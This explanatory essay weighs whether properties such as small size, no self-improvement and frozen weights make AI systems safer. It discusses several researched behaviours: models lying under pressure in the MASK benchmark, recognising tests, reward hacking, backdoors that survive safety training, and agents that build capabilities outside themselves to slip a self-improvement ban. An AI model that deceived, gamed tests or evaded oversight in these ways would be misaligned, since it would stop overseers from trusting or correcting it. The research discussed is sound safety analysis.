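# Properties that could make AI systems relatively safe: size, self-improvement, continual learning, training data and optimisation

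## Which properties are meant, and which dangers are they meant to prevent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in size, training data, goals and how much they can change after release. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep such systems from doing serious harm, ask whether some of these differences affect catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. If they do, developers can lower that risk by choosing which kind of system to build, before adding any safeguards.

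The usual answers are lists of properties. Many of the proposed properties concern supervision: a person approves every consequential action, say, or the system does its reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. A shorter and blunter list, which one participant offered in an online discussion among safety researchers, mostly concerns the system itself. In plain words, a system may be relatively safe if:

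1. it is not too big;
2. it does not improve itself;
3. it does not go on learning after release;
4. its developers choose its training data with care instead of throwing in everything they can find;
5. it gets no raw data from its environment;
6. it is not curious and does not seek novelty;
7. it does not try to maximise or minimise anything, or push anything to its limit;
8. it is not capable enough for people to cause a catastrophe with it.

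The participant hedged the list with a "maybe" and gave no arguments for any item, so the reasoning has to come from other work. Some items also need interpretation before anyone can test them. The participant didn't say how big "too big" is, and "not curious" could describe how a system learns or how it behaves.

### How developers make and use a current model

Almost all leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

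The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean their data, and can also remove duplicates and harmful material. The second and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers count the arithmetic operations this takes, called the training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

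In the third stage, developers refine the model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, they score its behaviour, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is right.

Developers then combine the model with other software and release it. Some keep the weights on their own computers and let users send requests. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter and nobody can recall. A model is frozen if its weights never change after release. But developers often go on to the sixth stage, keeping the system current by fine-tuning it again or connecting it to a database of recent facts. Many models now also work as agents. An agent is given a goal and tools such as a web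 browser, a memory or a computer interface, and it takes a series of actions with much less human help.

The eight properties apply at different points in this sequence. Developers choose the system's size and training data early. The ban on maximising matters most during reinforcement learning, because a score drives the changes at that stage. The ban on continual learning applies only once the system is in use. Self-improvement could happen at almost any stage, since an AI system can help write the training code, run the experiments or prepare the data for its successor.

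### An earlier and more systematic list

In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to tell developers which design choices could avoid or reduce safety problems. They sorted the characteristics already known to affect safety into three groups.

Internal characteristics are properties of the system itself, such as whether people can discern its goals and read its internal states, and whether it runs for long periods without a reset. They also include whether it has a model of itself with which it could predict the effects of changing its own goals or abilities, and whether it is disposed to make such changes.

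Incoming characteristics are about how the environment affects the system. Its feedback may change the system's behaviour. The system may be able to access its own code or the mechanism that produces its reward, or to change its own input and output channels. This group also includes the operator's ability to halt the system or correct its goals while it runs.

Outgoing characteristics concern how the system affects the world. They cover whether it controls a robotic hand or a steering wheel, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as they would if it helped run an energy grid.

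A second, more exploratory part of the survey covers broader dimensions, from types of input and output to types of motivation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish three levels of self-modification in this part. A system may have no memory and start afresh with each input, it may change its learned weights or rules through a fixed learning algorithm, or it may be able to rewrite any part of its code. They also suggest giving a system a goal with an upper limit, beyond which further effort gains nothing, so that it has a reason to stop. This suggestion is close to the seventh item on the list of eight.

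Both lists cover self-modification, learning and input, but each has gaps. The survey has no separate entry for size and does not fully cover quantitative features such as performance and generality. The list of eight omits the operator's power to intervene and the importance of what the system controls, so a small, frozen model without curiosity could satisfy most of the list even if it ran a power station and had no off switch.

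### The routes to catastrophe

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deliberately left out malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly, but any account of catastrophic risk has to include such misuse. People can use such a system to break into computer networks or develop weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Whether such help leads to mass harm also depends on obstacles outside the model, such as obtaining materials, and the size of those obstacles is hard to judge.

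Harm can also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. It must have a propensity to use them that way. People must also deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to execute code.

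The propensity could arise without anyone intending it. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train on a measurable score as a proxy. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers grew more persuasive to the raters without getting more answers right. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Both failures were harmless. The worry is that a far more capable system could learn a wrong goal in the same way and be able to resist correction.

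Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight worrying traits, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose). Their overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The studies found some evidence of most of the traits, but none did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Both assessments lag behind the systems now in use (Uuk and colleagues cover models only up to mid-2025), so neither offers much reassurance about today's strongest models.

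A third danger is that capabilities grow too fast for anyone to oversee them. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for the repeated process, whether an AI system improves its own files or builds a new system. Capabilities may then advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond. The danger from this speed is indirect. It makes misuse and loss of control harder to prevent, because a safeguard designed for one generation of systems may be used on the next before anyone has tested it there.

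Another danger is that a system's behaviour gradually drifts after developers have tested it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a system which runs for long periods without a reset has more time to depart from its specification, and that a late modification, even one made just before release, can void all the earlier validation. Drift can occur even when the model's weights are frozen, because the model can receive inputs unlike anything in its tests and users can discover new ways round its safeguards.

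### Three ways in which a property can help

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four categories of argument that developers can use to make the case that a system will not take any of these routes. Two of these categories fit the list of eight well.

One is inability, which means the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored computers with plenty of computing power. To show this, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out how the system might cause a catastrophe, either by itself or with someone using it. The team then designs simpler stand-in tasks that any such plan would require, and developers fine-tune the system to do them as well as it can. The argument for inability holds if the system still fails and will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Its weakness is that attackers may find a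 strategy or a piece of helper software that the red team did not think of.

The other is trustworthiness, which means that the system could do the harm but has no motive to. Clymer and colleagues describe it more carefully as robustly behaving as the developers intend. This is much harder to establish, because a system waiting for a better opportunity to do harm would also behave well in tests. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out will take fundamental research advances.

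A property can also help by making a system easier to check. This gives people better grounds for believing claims about the system's ability and motive to cause harm, though it removes neither. Freezing the weights is the clearest example, because last month's test results still describe the same model.

The other two categories in *Safety Cases* are control, which relies on outside measures such as monitoring, and deference to trusted AI advisers. Neither has a counterpart among the eight properties.

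| Property | Routes it mainly bears on | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Not too big | Misuse; loss of control | Too weak to do the harm; perhaps easier to inspect |
| No self-improvement | Growth too fast for oversight; loss of control; drift | Abilities stay where people last measured them |
| No continual learning | Drift | Tests made before release stay valid for longer |
| Curated training data | Misuse; loss of control | Less dangerous knowledge; fewer bad patterns to copy |
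| No raw data from the environment | Loss of control; drift | Fewer inputs that nobody has examined |
| Not curious | Loss of control; drift | No drive to explore beyond the task |
| Does not maximise | Loss of control | Little to gain from pushing a flawed score to its extreme |
| Not capable enough for catastrophic misuse | Misuse | Too weak to give decisive help |

Six of the eight rows list loss of control as a danger, and one lists growth too fast for oversight. Those six properties should not count as six separate layers of protection, since properties that work in similar ways may fail for the same reason.

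Clymer and colleagues also expect that as AI systems grow stronger, developers will have to stop relying on the systems' inability to cause harm and rely instead on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually perhaps on what AI advisers report. If they are right, the properties that make systems safe by keeping them weak will stop working first.

### Safer at equal capability, or safer because weaker

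The list answers the question of which kind of system one would rather see built if capability were held constant. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, prefers agents built from smaller language models to other systems of equal capability. A property that makes a system safer at the same capability lowers the risk with little loss of usefulness. Other properties may still lower the risk, but only by giving up things that people want the system to do, which a less cautious developer can then offer.

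The eighth item fails by definition because it is a limit on capability. The bans on self-improvement and continual learning are harder to classify. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that forbidding all learning outside the laboratory would make many applications impossible, but a system that no longer learns may perform just as well on a task that hardly changes.

AI systems can also be strong in some abilities and weak in others. A system that excels at designing drugs but knows nothing about computer networks or its own training may be as useful to a chemist as a general system and much less able to escape human control, though it could still help someone design a poison. It is safer at equal capability if capability means usefulness to the chemist, but by any general measure it is safer because it is weaker. Anyone comparing systems therefore needs to state which abilities are held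 fixed.

### Safe is not the same as aligned

One critic in the original discussion objected that the exercise blurs alignment and safety. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned if it pursues the objectives that a given party intends it to pursue. A system is safe if it does not cause a catastrophe, so one with the wrong goals can still be safe if it is too weak or too confined to cause one. Uuk and colleagues add that a system perfectly aligned with its developers will remain controllable, but that developers may also keep control of an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures.

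The critic's examples are measures that can make a system safer without making it better aligned. Putting a human in the loop makes almost any system safer, but it does almost nothing to improve the system's goals, and it helps far less once the system is more intelligent than the human. Depriving a system of situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is, how it was trained and whether it is being tested, may also make it safer. But a system meant to do good needs to know the state of the world it acts in, so this measure works against alignment.

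The researcher who asked the question mostly agreed, but replied that safety without good goals is still worth having as long as nobody treats it as the final aim. He added that withholding situational awareness can be a good way to remove abilities that a system does not need for its task.

The reply seems right for systems with limited tasks, but the critic's point is stronger for superhuman general systems. None of the eight properties gives a system good goals. At most, they restrict what it can do with bad goals or how hard it pursues them. A superhuman general system that is safe but unaligned mainly gives its developers time to solve alignment, which helps only if they have enough of a lead to do so before somebody else causes an accident.

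## Is a smaller system safer?

The list of eight begins with "not too big", but a system can be small by one measure and large by another. One measure is training compute. Another is the number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights. A third is inference compute, the arithmetic done each time someone uses the finished model. It grows with the amount of text the model writes before it reaches an answer.

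For ordinary language models, a standard approximation connects parameters with training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. After training, only the prediction step remains, so this model uses about 2N, or 14 billion, operations for every token it reads or writes.

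A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) examines Qwen3 models of different sizes, all of which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.44 billion parameters outside its vocabulary table and, by the formula, took about 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That is slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter example took, though that model is 16 times as large. This matters because most arguments for small systems are about parameters, while the laws count training compute.

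### Fewer dangerous abilities

The simplest argument is that small models can do less. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and factual accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If harmful abilities follow the same pattern, a small enough model will lack them.

Size is only one source of ability, though. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, found that OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 raised its score on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, a gain comparable to that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Both models are old now, but the result shows that a model can improve substantially while its parameter count stays the same. The argument for small systems also relies on their being less capable, so it can't show that they are safer than large systems of equal capability.

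### Less room for unspoken reasoning

Paul Christiano's case for agents built from smaller language models compares systems of equal capability. Such an agent matches a larger model by splitting the task into steps and writing them out in ordinary language. People can read the steps and intervene. They can also judge whether each step looks sensible, so developers have less reason to train on final results, which is what leads to reward hacking. Christiano also expects less risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. He thinks this risk grows with the complexity of the part that developers train as a single unit.

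Other researchers doubted that developers would build agents this way. They expected that training the whole agent end to end in complicated environments would be fastest, and that the resulting agent would not be especially easy to audit. They were partly right. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that reason at length before answering rely heavily on reinforcement learning that scores outcomes, and such training might stop rewarding legible reasoning, especially if developers scale it up. The advantage Christiano described therefore depends on both the size of the agent's model and how developers train the agent.

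A further objection is that words express only part of a person's thinking. People use words to prompt ideas in themselves and others, and much of the thinking happens between one word and the next. Language models also do a lot of unseen computation before producing each token.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate an upper bound on that hidden work. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can perform between two points that people can read. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 9. For Google's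 Gemma 3 models, the upper bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion.

The larger model has more room for unspoken reasoning, but with 27 times the parameters it has only 2.6 times the depth. Depth grows mainly with the number of layers, and widening each layer adds little. Architecture affects depth far more than size does. If a network passes hidden information directly from one token to the next, the depth grows with the length of the text. If it keeps a memory that nobody can read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put no limit on the depth. A small model of that kind could hide more reasoning than a large model of the usual kind. These figures are upper bounds, and a model may use much less depth than they allow.

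With the usual architecture, some reasoning has to be written out, however the model is trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a theorem that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task, one in which each step depends on earlier steps, into a few tokens. Xin tested how much real models can do without writing out their reasoning. The models had to give the final arrangement of four letters in four boxes after between 2 and 24 swaps. When they could write only the answer, the Qwen3 models that had gone through the later training stages solved 9% of two-swap problems at 0.6 billion parameters and 58% at 14 billion. With four or more swaps, even the largest did no better than chance.

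That supports Christiano, but Xin's main result is evidence against his view. Xin put a wrong but possible arrangement into a partly written solution and let the model continue. The 14-billion-parameter models carried the mistake through to their answers 97–100% of the time, and the 0.6-billion-parameter models only 16–18% of the time. Much of the gap exists because the smallest models can't track the boxes anyway. But when Xin counted only problems on which a model's own steps had been right up to that point, the smallest model with later training followed the altered step only 44% of the time. A small model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less about why it gave its answer than a larger model's does.

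The task is artificial, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Xin also cites work from 2023 in which larger models depended less on their written steps across many ordinary tasks. Both findings can be true if large models depend on written steps only for problems they find hard. Christiano's preference for small models would then hold best for tasks of middling difficulty, which are too hard for the model to do without written steps but easy enough for it to get those steps right.

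Longer reasoning may also improve behaviour directly. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended deception less often when they reasoned first, and that the effect grew with the length of the reasoning. If that holds for agents, Christiano's exchange of size for written steps has a second benefit.

### Fewer behaviours to rule out, and less to inspect

One contributor to the original discussion argued that the more values a model's weights can take, the more models will meet any given set of safety requirements. Developers accept a model that meets all the requirements, but the models that meet them may behave very differently on untested inputs.

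The counting is correct, but at any practical size, testing would remove little of the uncertainty. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, 7 billion weights take 112 billion bits. A pass-or-fail test that eliminates half of the remaining candidates removes one bit of uncertainty, so a million such tests would remove only a million bits. Even 0.6 billion weights take almost 10 billion bits. Counting also exaggerates the problem, as the same contributor conceded, because training can reach only some of the possible models, and many of those may behave identically where it matters. Large networks often cope with new inputs better than small ones do, which counting alone would not lead us to expect. The argument is strong only for systems so small that people can check every case.

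Smaller models take less compute to inspect. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a fixed amount of compute allows ten times as many tests on a model one-tenth the size. Xin, an independent researcher, ran 7,200 test items on each of 25 models using a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which would be impossible with the largest systems.

But methods developed on small models may not transfer to large ones. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked inside 11 models for signals that distinguish a test from ordinary use. In Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 family, the signal was clearest in the final layers at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and in the first few layers at 14 and 32 billion. Checking only the layers where the signal was clearest in the small models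 would therefore have missed the clearest signal in the large ones.

### Shrinking a system without weakening it

Small systems would be far more attractive if they did not have to be weak. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed using progress in AI to make small systems capable. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a system. Drexler assumed a difficult starting point, in which AI systems can already design better AI systems and nobody understands how they work. He suggested having these systems make the next system as small as possible, rather than smarter, while it kept passing a set of tests.

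The tests would require the system to learn new subjects from suitable lessons, so the shrunken system would remain an excellent learner. It would lose anything it didn't need for learning. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest learner would have none. It would also lose plans directed at the outside world, because they require detailed information about that world.

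Developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject, using material they had audited. One copy might become superhuman at aircraft design with no knowledge of politics. A second round of shrinking could remove the copy's ability to learn, and if it started every task from the same saved state, it would carry nothing over from one job to the next. Several of these specialists could work together on tasks that none could do alone.

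Drexler ran no experiments, and he raised serious difficulties himself. It may be very hard to judge what a system could infer from what it has been taught. Safe specialists might also form an unsafe whole, which is why he wrote that the techniques cannot ensure safety on their own. An opaque system might also contain a plan hidden inside structures that its task requires. For this last problem, he proposed starting from an earlier version that posed no problem and rebuilding the needed functions in a new, compact form, so that nobody would have to understand the old structures before discarding them.

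The proposal also allows a small system to be more capable than a cautious developer might want. The shrunken learner is designed to be able to improve itself without any fixed limit, so it satisfies the first item on the list of eight but violates the second. If Drexler's specialists are safer, it is because they know and retain little.

### Does bad behaviour grow with size?

Knowing a model's abilities does little to help us predict whether it will misuse them. Researchers have measured several kinds of bad behaviour across models of different sizes, with conflicting results.

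A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal signals over prompts that resembled tests and over prompts that resembled ordinary use, and used the difference as a probe. They then measured how well the probe separated the two kinds of prompt in 400 new examples. They reported that recognition rises with model size according to a power law. However, they excluded the Qwen models, which did not show the increase, because of concerns that those models had seen test data.

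Manek used the same kind of probe but included Qwen again, testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test set. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, Qwen 2.5's score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.873, came from a model with 1 billion parameters.

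Manek's results make a universal power law unlikely. They do not show that large models are worse at recognising tests, because a probe detects whether information is present in a simple form, not whether the model uses it. When Manek asked the models directly, the 1-billion-parameter model with the strongest internal signal was right only 51% of the time. Still, the small models' scores weaken the hope that a small model will be unable to tell a test from real use.

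Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all of the error is consistent and 1 if none of it is. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence.

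As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. Errors on the hardest questions tended to become less coherent, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

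These results count against the idea that larger models must come to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. They are not evidence that large models are more dangerous overall, because incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 6 is variance, and a large one has an error of 4, of which 3 is variance. Incoherence rises from 60% to 75%, but consistent error falls from 4 to 1. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if the training score itself differs from what people want.

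Christiano's exchange of size for written steps has a drawback. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions across all the tasks and leading models they measured. An agent that makes up for a small model by taking many more steps may be easier to read but less predictable.

The evidence on deception is no clearer. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues pressured models to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press statement, and then asked neutral questions to find out what the models believed. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, honesty had a rank correlation of -0.60 with training compute, so models trained with more compute tended to lie more.

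Part of that may come from the scoring. The benchmark counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief about a question. Small models know less, so they may look more honest than they are. Differences between developers were also large. Llama 3.1 405B, a very big model, lied in 28% of cases, and Grok 2 lied in 63%.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested open models on prompts that gave them no reason to deceive. Larger models tended to deceive less, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation. *DecepEval* (2026) tested newer systems and found that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived at similar rates, even though Opus is more capable. Incentives had a large effect in the same tests. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived much less than either Anthropic model under neutral conditions, but more than both when it had an incentive to deceive.

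Being small also does little to protect a model from corruption. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters on narrow sets of bad advice, and the models then behaved harmfully on unrelated questions. Poisoning a small model can take about as many malicious documents as poisoning a large one. The clearest result in favour of small models is that misbehaviour planted by researchers survived safety training best in the largest models.

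Overall, size predicts what a model can do much better than it predicts how the model will behave. A small model that lies or follows a poisoned instruction can usually do less damage, which is the argument from weakness again.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators base thresholds on training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The main thresholds are now as follows.

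| Rule | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers must publish information about the model and report critical incidents; those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |
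| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers have similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | The treaty would ban the training run; inspectors would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 |

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In 2025 it published a draft treaty that would cap training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, but no government has adopted it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some twenty times the cap. By C ≈ 6ND, even the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could not train it again under the treaty, although the finished model runs on a good home computer.

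### How the line moves

Systems trained with less than a fixed amount of FLOP can become more capable over time, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log 10 / log g years to fall tenfold. An ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 after about 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6 and 0.6 years if g is 60.

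The 3x figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language prediction halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Later work from Epoch AI, which placed many benchmarks on a common scale, gave roughly 6x, again with wide uncertainty. Aaron Scher of MIRI proposed 60x in 2025, in what he presented as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. That figure is for catching up with an ability that somebody already has, which is easier than reaching it first because latecomers can learn from the leader's methods and outputs.

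Even the slowest of the three rates, 3x a year, is a problem for a law that relies on a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need less than a tenth of that now, and a model with that ability could fall well below the Act's threshold.

Distillation helps small models catch up with larger ones faster. The word now means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which is much less ambitious than Drexler's scheme. The student learns from worked examples, so it can pick up some abilities with far less training than the teacher needed. If regulators apply the formula to the student alone, they leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

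A small model can also narrow the gap with larger ones by working longer on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining and improving many attempts at an answer. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Measures of training compute don't include this extra work. However, a model that lacks an essential skill can't always make up for it by working longer.

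Users can also add tools, better instructions and specialised data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Governments hold some of the most useful data, such as records of undisclosed software flaws, so the developer may be unable to test what its model could do with that data.

The compute used to train a model could afterwards run many copies of it. Training takes 6ND operations and running takes 2N per token, so the same compute could process 3D tokens, three times the length of the training data. For the model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, that is 6 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 1,900 copies busy for a year at 100 tokens a second each. Many copies can search for software flaws or send fraudulent messages in parallel. They are less useful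 for a problem that needs one long chain of thought, and they share the same weaknesses. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from several runs of one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, but the bias stayed the same.

### What a threshold is for

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should serve as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and should not be the only basis for deciding what the developer must do about them. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter that takes little effort to apply, is hard to evade and is easy to correct. For now, nobody has a better measure that is available before training begins.

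This is a good defence of the EU's rule. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The defence works less well for a small model that becomes dangerous after release through long reasoning or special data, because nothing about its training would have prompted a closer look. Goemans and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep rules for models and add rules for the companies that build them, the systems built on top of them and the cloud services that run them. California's revenue test is already a step towards regulating companies.

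The same defence doesn't work for MIRI's cap, because the cap forbids training above the line instead of selecting models for scrutiny. Even if inspectors can verify how much compute a developer uses, better methods would let developers build increasingly capable models below the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Without that restriction, the cap would have to be cut tenfold every 2.1 years at the lowest of the three rates, or every 1.3 years at 6x, to hold abilities constant. After two such cuts, it would forbid training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

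## What does a ban on self-improvement prevent?

The second of the eight properties is that the system does not improve itself. People use "self-improvement" for three activities. A system can edit its own weights or the code that trains them. It can leave its weights unchanged and rewrite the software around them, such as its instructions, its tools or the program that decides when to call the model. It can also do research that helps build a better successor, without changing itself.

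One way to write a ban is to use the three levels of self-modification in the 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. The ban could allow a fixed learning algorithm to change a system's weights but forbid the system to rewrite any part of its code. Few working systems could rewrite any part of their code in 2019, because systems that can do so become very unstable. But the level depends on what one counts as part of the system. If an agent can rewrite all of its software except a frozen model, the model is at the lowest level and the agent is near the highest. When an AI system does research to build its successor, that research has no level, because it doesn't change the system doing it.

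The survey also notes that developers usually allow a lot of self-modification during training and restrict it for testing and release. This timing helps prevent drift but does little to limit AI research, which mostly happens inside the developer's laboratory before release.

### The classical argument

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a reason to expect that the intelligence explosion Good had predicted would be abrupt. People have greatly improved their tools and knowledge, but they have not redesigned their own brains. An AI system that rewrote its own algorithms would improve its ability to make further improvements, so each gain would help produce the next. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stop quickly or to keep accelerating. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

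The argument usually adds that a system that plans ahead has a reason to improve itself even if nobody asks it to, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that a disposition to self-improvement may arise in any long-term planner in a sufficiently open environment. They warn that it would set the system against its operator, who wants to avoid modifications and the risks they bring.

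If all this is right, a ban would prevent a system from becoming too capable for its safeguards between inspections. Developers also would not have to prove that the goals they had checked in one version would stay the same when the system rewrote itself.

### A powerful system with a fixed design

Yudkowsky calls a system under such a ban a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" agent. He was a main contributor to Arbital, an online reference work. Its entry *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a first powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. People continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. The AI's advantage could come from sheer computing power. The entry's example is a system that runs on Google's or Amazon's computing cluster and can design nanotechnology.

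This agent could therefore be enormous without improving itself, whereas Drexler's shrunken learner is small but does improve itself. Keeping a system small may even conflict with banning self-improvement, since a developer who gives up the gains from self-improvement may need a larger system to make up for them.

Arbital also explains why MIRI did not restrict its attention to such designs. Nobody knows whether one could reach a decisive level of ability before a less cautious rival did, because that depends on how much self-modification adds and at what stage. It is also not enough for developers to intend that a system won't improve itself. An agent whose methods differ greatly from the ones it would choose might build the missing parts outside itself, just as people who couldn't edit their own brains built calculators to do arithmetic in a way that brains don't. Overseers would have to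 catch the agent every time it tried this.

A critic commenting on the entry saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing other AI systems. The critic argued that if developers can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's makes the new ones only slightly harder to control. If developers can't control this year's systems, they have already lost, whatever those systems go on to build. On this view, refusing such help is just a choice to develop AI more slowly and less efficiently, which works only if competitors do the same.

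The reply was that AI systems will be far better at designing AI than at keeping it under control. Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved itself to some extent, but Lenat had to deal with every problem of control. The critic agreed that researchers can test by experiment whether a new design is more capable, but may need human judgement to tell whether it is safe. He still thought AI would probably be some help with control.

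The weaker version of the reply seems right. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to give the biggest boost to work whose results are easy to verify, such as making a finished model run faster. Much of the work on control is hard to verify. A ban would therefore be most valuable while AI can speed up work on capabilities but people still have to do most of the work on control.

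### Agents that rewrite their own software

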